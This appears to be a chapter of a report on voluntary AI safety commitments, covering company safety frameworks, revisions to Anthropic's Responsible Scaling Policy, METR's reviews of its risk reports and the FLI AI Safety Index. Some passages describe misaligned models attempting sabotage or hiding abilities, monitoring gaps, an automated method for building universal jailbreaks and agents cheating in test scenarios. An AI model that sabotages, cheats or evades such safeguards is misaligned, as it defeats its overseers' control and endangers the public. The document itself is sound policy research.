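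| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of its "High" thresholds until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

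Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 cover all nine elements in METR's table. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting development or deployment, although the Seoul signatories had promised to do both in extreme cases. Companies most often left out the elements that could force them to give up a product, and all of them included oversight and a plan for updates. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm rule and a loosely worded intention count the same.

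Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found much less. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The group works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

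Much of the shortfall came from vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has broken its own rule.

xAI's record shows how a company can publish a framework without being bound by it. Its draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework a month later left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released the model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having promised in its framework to share such results.

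Companies have also revised their most demanding promises. In its December 2025 survey, METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text allowed revisions if companies gave their reasons. Stelling and colleagues had found earlier changes that weakened a framework without a clear justification.

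Most evidence that companies have put their pledges into practice comes from the companies themselves. According to the institute's 2026 index, Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. Anthropic's entry is based on its answers to a survey.

### Whether the date helped

The timing is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published. The number of frameworks rose from four to twelve in the six months around the Paris summit and then stayed at twelve until at least the end of the year. If companies had published whenever they were ready, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The lack of growth afterwards also suggests that the pressure ended with the summit. A company that had missed the date gained little by publishing a month later, and nobody could fine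 it for waiting longer.

It is harder to show that companies keep dated promises more often than vague ones. Of the ten companies that signed both pledges, eight published a framework, while the same ten averaged 63% on the White House indicators. But publishing one document is much easier than doing thirty things, some of them expensive. Cost and self-interest also affect whether companies keep a promise, with or without a deadline. For example, all sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do, although they had no deadline for doing so.

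Both pledges covered model weights, so they can be compared more closely on this point. By the end of 2024, almost a year and a half after Meta signed the White House pledge, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia had published nothing that earned them a point for protecting weights. All three then included weight security in the frameworks they published around the Paris deadline, too late for Wang and colleagues to count. Here, asking for a document by a set date seems to have produced a public commitment that the older pledge had not, though the commitment alone doesn't show that the companies changed their practices.

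The other explanation is that the companies that kept their promises were already the most willing to act. All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 published a framework, and two of its founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had done so before anyone asked them to in Seoul. Of the other fourteen signatories, only six published one. Most Forum members also had large businesses and staff who could write such a document. Some companies that published nothing may have thought their models too weak to need one.

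Willingness does not explain every case. Cohere and Nvidia had scored only 43% and 50% on the White House promises, yet both published a framework, while IBM had scored 53% and did not. The Seoul pledge's deadline may have persuaded a few companies to publish that would otherwise have waited, but the pledge left each company to decide how much its framework would require. The six frameworks from companies outside the Forum were weaker, averaging 14% on SaferAI's criteria even with G42's relatively high score, compared with 24% for the six Forum members.

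## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no law required one. Anthropic took on costly safeguards that its rivals didn't have to match. It hoped to be rewarded later by other developers copying the policy and governments eventually requiring similar safeguards of everyone. Many developers did publish similar policies. Governments moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

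### Safeguards tied to danger levels

The original policy consisted largely of if-then promises, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the third version. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, for example in the biology needed to make a weapon, the company would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for less capable models, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

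Anthropic's policy was that it would stop if its safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels."

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to the policy's restrictions through earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the American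 government to act.

In the same month Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out simple ways of getting better answers from a model, such as having it reason step by step, so they might have understated what the model could do. In one area the company had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic was unusually open about these small breaches, but it dealt with some of them by relaxing the rules, which it could not have done if the rules had been law.

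### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the theory behind the policy a "race to the top," in which a careful company shows that strong safeguards are practical and so raises the standard that others have to meet. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei added that the effect is far stronger when the careful company is at the frontier. This limits how much safety the theory can justify, because if Anthropic paused alone for long enough to fall behind, it would lose the position that makes others pay attention to its example.

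Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks as a success and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones "within a few months." OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Nine more companies had followed by the end of 2025, most of them around the deadline governments set for the Paris summit. The governments' request therefore probably did more than competition to spread the frameworks, though Anthropic deserves some credit because its own framework helped inspire the request.

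The policy also changed conduct, at least at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company described the ASL-3 safeguards it was building. It planned to run *classifiers*, smaller AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous material as it appears. Slower checks would then look for anything the classifiers had missed. To protect the weights, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access, plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder, and search its offices for listening devices.

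Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, 20 months after it first published the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. The company says the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that some other developers have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. These classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks are, because they cost money to run and block some customers' requests.

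Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights. It argued that the main biological threat came from the many people who could use a trick shared online to get around the safeguards, rather than from the few employees capable of theft.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, the danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question of biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had judged its SL5 security standard "currently not possible"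 and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
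|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that neither users nor weight thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that help expert teams to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4, one step below SL5 |
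| Models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Models that automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour and obtain outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff, including its chief executive, and the models themselves |

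The middle column lists mostly tasks, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes do, and the right-hand column lists results. Anthropic expects to achieve the recommended results for basic weapons and for sabotage, but it guarantees none of them. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry. In the rewrite, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and mentions of cyberattacks from the policy. Williams and Freund point out that it gave no explanation.

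A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, research on the models' behaviour, and public policy. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It hopes that publishing them will protect slow or unglamorous work from more urgent commercial demands, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, launching its unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects was an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

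The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic gives its view of the overall danger and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve the report. If they decide to go ahead partly because other companies have already created the risk and Anthropic would add little to it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the report too.

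Outside review is required only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. People inside Anthropic or on its governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information.

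In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. First, it will delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model at the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, again delaying if it has to. Third, if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

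None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. Yet the company gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It wrote that the situation had not arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026. Some strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review and approve the reviewers, and by requiring the company to disclose each redaction in a public report. Another change weakened it. All staff with regular clearance were originally entitled to read the unredacted report, but since July Anthropic has been required to give only 200 employees that access and the rest a lightly redacted version. The company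 cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

The company put more effort into defining the automated-research threshold, which triggers the policy's strongest duties. Until February 2026 the policy had two such thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold.

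Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, progress is ninefold a year and the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9).

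Anthropic specified in July that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress without the tools would have fallen to a quarter of its normal rate, and they restore it to normal. The tools have quadrupled the rate, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate suggests that progress will stay steady. But outsiders would find it very hard to check what would have happened without the tools.

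### Was it still the same promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in a blog post that the biggest change was the move away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund write that his and the company's argument begins with the collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses much of its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken.

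Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason to conclude that its models were still below a threshold, because declaring that one had crossed it could trigger enormous expense or a pause. With less at stake under the new policy, it says, it can describe the danger more candidly. The company also points out that it always intended to revise the policy as it learned more.

Critics reply that Anthropic gave up its most important promise. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objected that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. This was one of nine complaints about the company in a list that Mowshowitz summarised in October 2026. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken, including its strict biological safeguards and its decision to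 delay a model called Mythos.

Many people had taken the original promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The exception for careless rivals had made the promise conditional from the beginning, at least in principle, and this was much clearer after October 2024. The rewrite changed the starting point as well as the presentation. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals proved careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it must raise if rivals prove careful or if it has a clear lead.

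If everyone knew what every developer was doing, the two arrangements might often produce the same result. In practice, developers know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The outcome therefore depends largely on the default, which used to keep the strong safeguards in force when Anthropic was unsure about its rivals but now leaves it free to continue without them.

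The timing somewhat supports the view that Anthropic changed the promise when it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026 the company said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower automated-research threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on much the same risk, so it was not avoiding the analysis altogether, but it no longer had to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

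Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably break or escape through the exception. They concede, however, that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments and rivals to act. A report in which Anthropic says the risk is unacceptably high, but releases the model anyway, would not have the same effect.

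They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its roadmap goals or board approval before it releases the most capable models. They add that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation, because only a rule that covers every developer would solve the problem it describes. They also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, though it is unclear how far Anthropic's example influenced them.

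### Outside reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic offered greater openness partly to make up for the weaker promise, and outsiders have been able to test that openness. The company had started to be more open before it rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and published a review by METR alongside the report.

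METR's later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it found that the section on automated research in the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published an updated review to cover the changes. The reviews seem to have improved the reports within weeks.

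Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, within the promised six months. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm misaligned models might do. The company rated the risk as "low," up from "very low" in February.

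In October, three METR researchers examined that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

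This agreement is much less reassuring than it might seem, because safety that depends on a model's limited ability disappears as models improve, and Anthropic's business is to improve them. The company had written in version 3.0 that an argument about sabotage could rely heavily on limited abilities at first but would need more support later. According to METR, that support was not yet in place.

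The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic later gave to embedded evaluators. After Anthropic commented on the review, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. A company with that right might suppress the worst reviews, but Anthropic allowed this one to be published unredacted, including its criticism.

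In November METR examined the other main danger, with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of research at Anthropic. The company redacted that evidence, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Competition was also Anthropic's main reason for no longer promising to pause, so the same pressure limits the openness that the company offered in place of that promise.

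Even so, the reports have persuaded at least one sceptic. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt their value.

### Which parts lasted

The implied promise to pause lasted two years and five months. Anthropic withdrew it before facing the choice it feared, between pausing while rivals continued and releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards, by contrast, were still part of the policy in July 2026, 14 months after Anthropic activated them, although no law had forced rivals to match them.

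Cost probably explains much of the difference. By 2026 Anthropic had already built the ASL-3 safeguards and could maintain them at a cost it considered reasonable, while the expense of SL4 security or a long pause still lay ahead. The safeguards also bring a benefit now. Amodei says the company has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A pause would have helped mainly if rivals or governments had responded to it, and by 2026 Anthropic no longer expected them to respond soon enough. One company's history is not enough to separate these causes from the convictions of the people who run it.

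A safeguard can also stay in a policy while it fails in practice. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), drew attention to an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk from basic chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low." Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, and the company disclosed this one in its August report.

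## The AI Safety Index and repeated public grading

A developer that weakens a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, pays no fine, but critics can still embarrass it. About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute gives the leading developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards." Bad publicity can come years before a fine would, and the four editions from December 2024 to July 2026 give some evidence of whether developers respond to it.

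### From evidence to a letter grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mostly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
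| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds, safeguards and oversight in the published framework |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblower protection |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, incident reporting, positions on new laws |

The index draws on company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. The survey covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers, who tests their models before release and how they test models that their own staff already use.

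Seven unpaid experts, most of them professors, then grade the companies. Each reviewer covers the domains closest to their expertise and decides how much each indicator matters. Reviewers compare a company with a fixed description of each grade, not with its rivals. An A+ counts as 4.3 points, an A as 4, an A− as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

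Because the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety carry as much weight together as the ten on information sharing. The institute also appears to round down when it turns scores back into letters, which can make a small change look larger. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the report still lists it as a C+.)

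How soon a new safety practice can affect a company's public grade depends on when the company adopts it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 for one edition and on 3 June 2026 for the next, which came out in early July. A practice adopted in late May could affect the grade within about six weeks, while one adopted the previous 9 November had to wait eight months.

### The grades since 2024

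Seven reviewers graded six companies in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The United Nations University called that report card "brutal" because the highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a C.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
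| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

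The seven companies graded in all of the last three editions averaged 1.40 in July 2025, 1.64 in December 2025 and 1.47 in July 2026. They seem to have improved and then lost more than half of the gain, but the institute changed its method during that period.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped two indicators based on one-off tests of how well models resisted attacks, and added three on whether companies had joined international commitments. Two new reviewers joined the panel, which then had eight members. For July 2026 two of the eight left and one new reviewer joined, and the institute added the indicators on serious incidents and military use.

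Z.ai and DeepSeek account for about two-thirds of the rise in December 2025. The institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation for the first time in that edition, and they commended some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from reviewers being better informed. But both companies' grades fell back in July 2026, when reviewers still had the explanation.

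Larger changes are easier to interpret. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. Its grades improved in four domains but fell on current harms, where a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its grades dropped in four domains, and it already had an F in the other two. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

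Existential safety remained the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade, a D+. (The Future of Life Institute also writes that no company exceeded a C−, which is true but looser than its own table.)

The panel's most serious complaint was that the top four companies had backed away from their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. Reviewers praised the detail in Anthropic's new framework and its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the loss of its most demanding commitment.

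### What companies did after a bad grade

The clearest response to the index is that more of the large American developers now answer its survey. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with improving their transparency by completing it. Five months earlier, the institute had named Google DeepMind in the headline of a press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Meta had not answered the survey, but did so in 2026 after the institute advised it to. No law requires companies to complete the survey, so legal deadlines are unlikely to explain the change.

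Companies responded differently to bad publicity. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a report on the December grades, listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst performers on existential safety. Meta answered the next survey, DeepSeek again did not, and neither did xAI, which had answered every earlier one. The grade may not have persuaded Meta to respond, because Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and the Future of Life Institute noticed a change in the company's attitude to advanced AI afterwards.

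The index's effect on whistleblower policies is less certain. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy by July 2025, and it had done so only after journalists revealed that it restricted criticism by its staff. Anthropic described its policy to the institute that autumn and promised to release a public version, which it had done by June 2026. The promise suggests that the index played some part. But California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI with whistleblower provisions, took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to act.

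Even the published policies are incomplete. Companies do fairly well on offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, but the best of them score at or near zero on how they investigate reports.

The index probably had less influence on safety frameworks. In December 2025 the institute praised Meta and xAI for publishing theirs, but both had promised governments they would do so before the Paris summit. Their fuller versions came out in 2026, as American and European legal deadlines approached. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which faced less legal pressure, offer a rough comparison. In December 2025 the institute advised them to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. By June 2026 none had published either, and the institute repeated the advice.

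Developers have also been slow to follow more demanding advice. In December 2025 the institute urged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones, and it repeated the request to all three in July. It also criticised Anthropic for not running a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In the next edition it found that no company had run one on its flagship model.

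Another long-running scorecard also shows no steady improvement. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has rated developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023 (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies scored worse in 2025 than before, although Stanford had made several indicators stricter and added four companies.

### A model of bad publicity

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, used game theory to study whether the press could make developers build safe products without any help from government. (One of the researchers had a small grant from the Future of Life Institute to organise a workshop on such models.)

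In each round of the game, one developer offers one user either a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one. The developer gains whenever the user adopts the product, but the user gains if it is safe and loses if it is not. Some users adopt everything and some refuse everything. Others follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable media investigate developers and are usually right, but their users have to pay for the information. Unreliable media are free and no more accurate than chance.

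The table shows average payoffs with typical values from the paper. Adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer, and safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1. A safe product is worth 0.4 to the user, and an unsafe one lowers the user's payoff by 0.8. Reliable media cost 0.1 and are right 90% of the time.

| What the user does | Safe product: user | Safe product: developer | Unsafe product: user | Unsafe product: developer |
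|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follows reliable media | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Follows unreliable media | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that skips safety earns 0.22 less with a user who follows reliable media and 0.1 more with any other user. Adopting safety is therefore more profitable only if enough users follow reliable media. The condition is *g*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*, where *g* is the share of users who follow reliable media, *q* is the chance that the media are right, *b* is the developer's gain from adoption and *c* is the cost of safety. With the values above, *g* must exceed 31%. Doubling the cost of safety would raise the required share to about 63%, as would reducing the media's accuracy to 70%.

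Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then let users and developers gradually switch to whichever strategies gave them higher payoffs. They found that, from an even starting mix of strategies, safe products and willing users could persist if safety lowered developers' payoffs by less than about 0.25 and getting reliable information lowered users' payoffs by less than about 0.35. The media had to be more accurate as either reduction grew.

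Even under good conditions, safety tended to rise and fall. Reliable media led developers to make safe products, but once most products were safe, users stopped paying for information and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then took advantage of those users until reliable media became worth paying for again.

The outcome also depended on the starting mix. Of more than a million possible starting mixes, 38.6% ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. With one set of parameter values, a population that started with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that started with 45% collapsed. The population could recover from the collapse in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally switched strategies at random.

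The AI Safety Index easily meets one of the model's conditions, because anyone can look up a grade for free. The condition about how much a change burdens a company also fits what companies did, since answering a survey is much easier than giving up the right to release a model. The paper's examples of successful publicity also involved fairly easy remedies. Google adjusted its search summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza, and OpenAI dropped contract clauses against criticism by former staff after the news site Vox exposed them.

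It is much less clear that customers act on the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the results to business readers as a reason to question suppliers' safety controls, but no company earned a B, so readers who wanted a supplier with that grade could not switch to one. The model also assumes that the person deciding whether to adopt a product is the one it might harm, although many victims of AI are not customers. It has users learn about a developer's conduct before they choose, so it leaves out the delay that weakens real penalties.

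### Do the grades reward disclosure?

A company can improve its grade by publishing more without making its models any safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it cannot verify what they tell it, and that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute does not grade it.

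Some indicators also measure cooperation with the Future of Life Institute. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. In early 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and at least one of its reviewers heads a group that campaigns for regulation. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a company that dislikes its grade can dismiss it more easily than it could dismiss a measurement of its models.

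The usual reply is that disclosure has value because outsiders can check what a company publishes. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic had written them. If a company keeps its tests secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any, so it should not get the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers also look beyond published policies. They marked down Meta's whistleblower protection because of how the company treated dissent, and the domain on current harms includes benchmark results that do not depend on what a company says about itself.

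The information-sharing domain has little effect on the order at the top. Without it, the July 2026 letter grades in the other five domains would average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. All four would score lower but keep their places. This answers only part of the objection, because the other domains also rely heavily on company documents. In risk assessment, for example, several companies received an F largely because they gave reviewers so little to assess.

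A high rank can also mislead people about a company's conduct. Krishan (2026) pointed out in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, was also facing questions about whether the American military had used its technology in a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the technology. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, but the company kept the best grade on current harms, a B−.

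### Rankings based on tests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the models themselves. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The researchers broke known *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, into parts. They built a program that recombined the parts into new attacks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other dangers. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, and ranked the models by the estimated cost of finding one.

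The security start-up Gray Swan launched a public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It runs models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by themselves, and measures, among other things, how often they cheat across 25 scenarios. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reported large gaps between models and the worst overall results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

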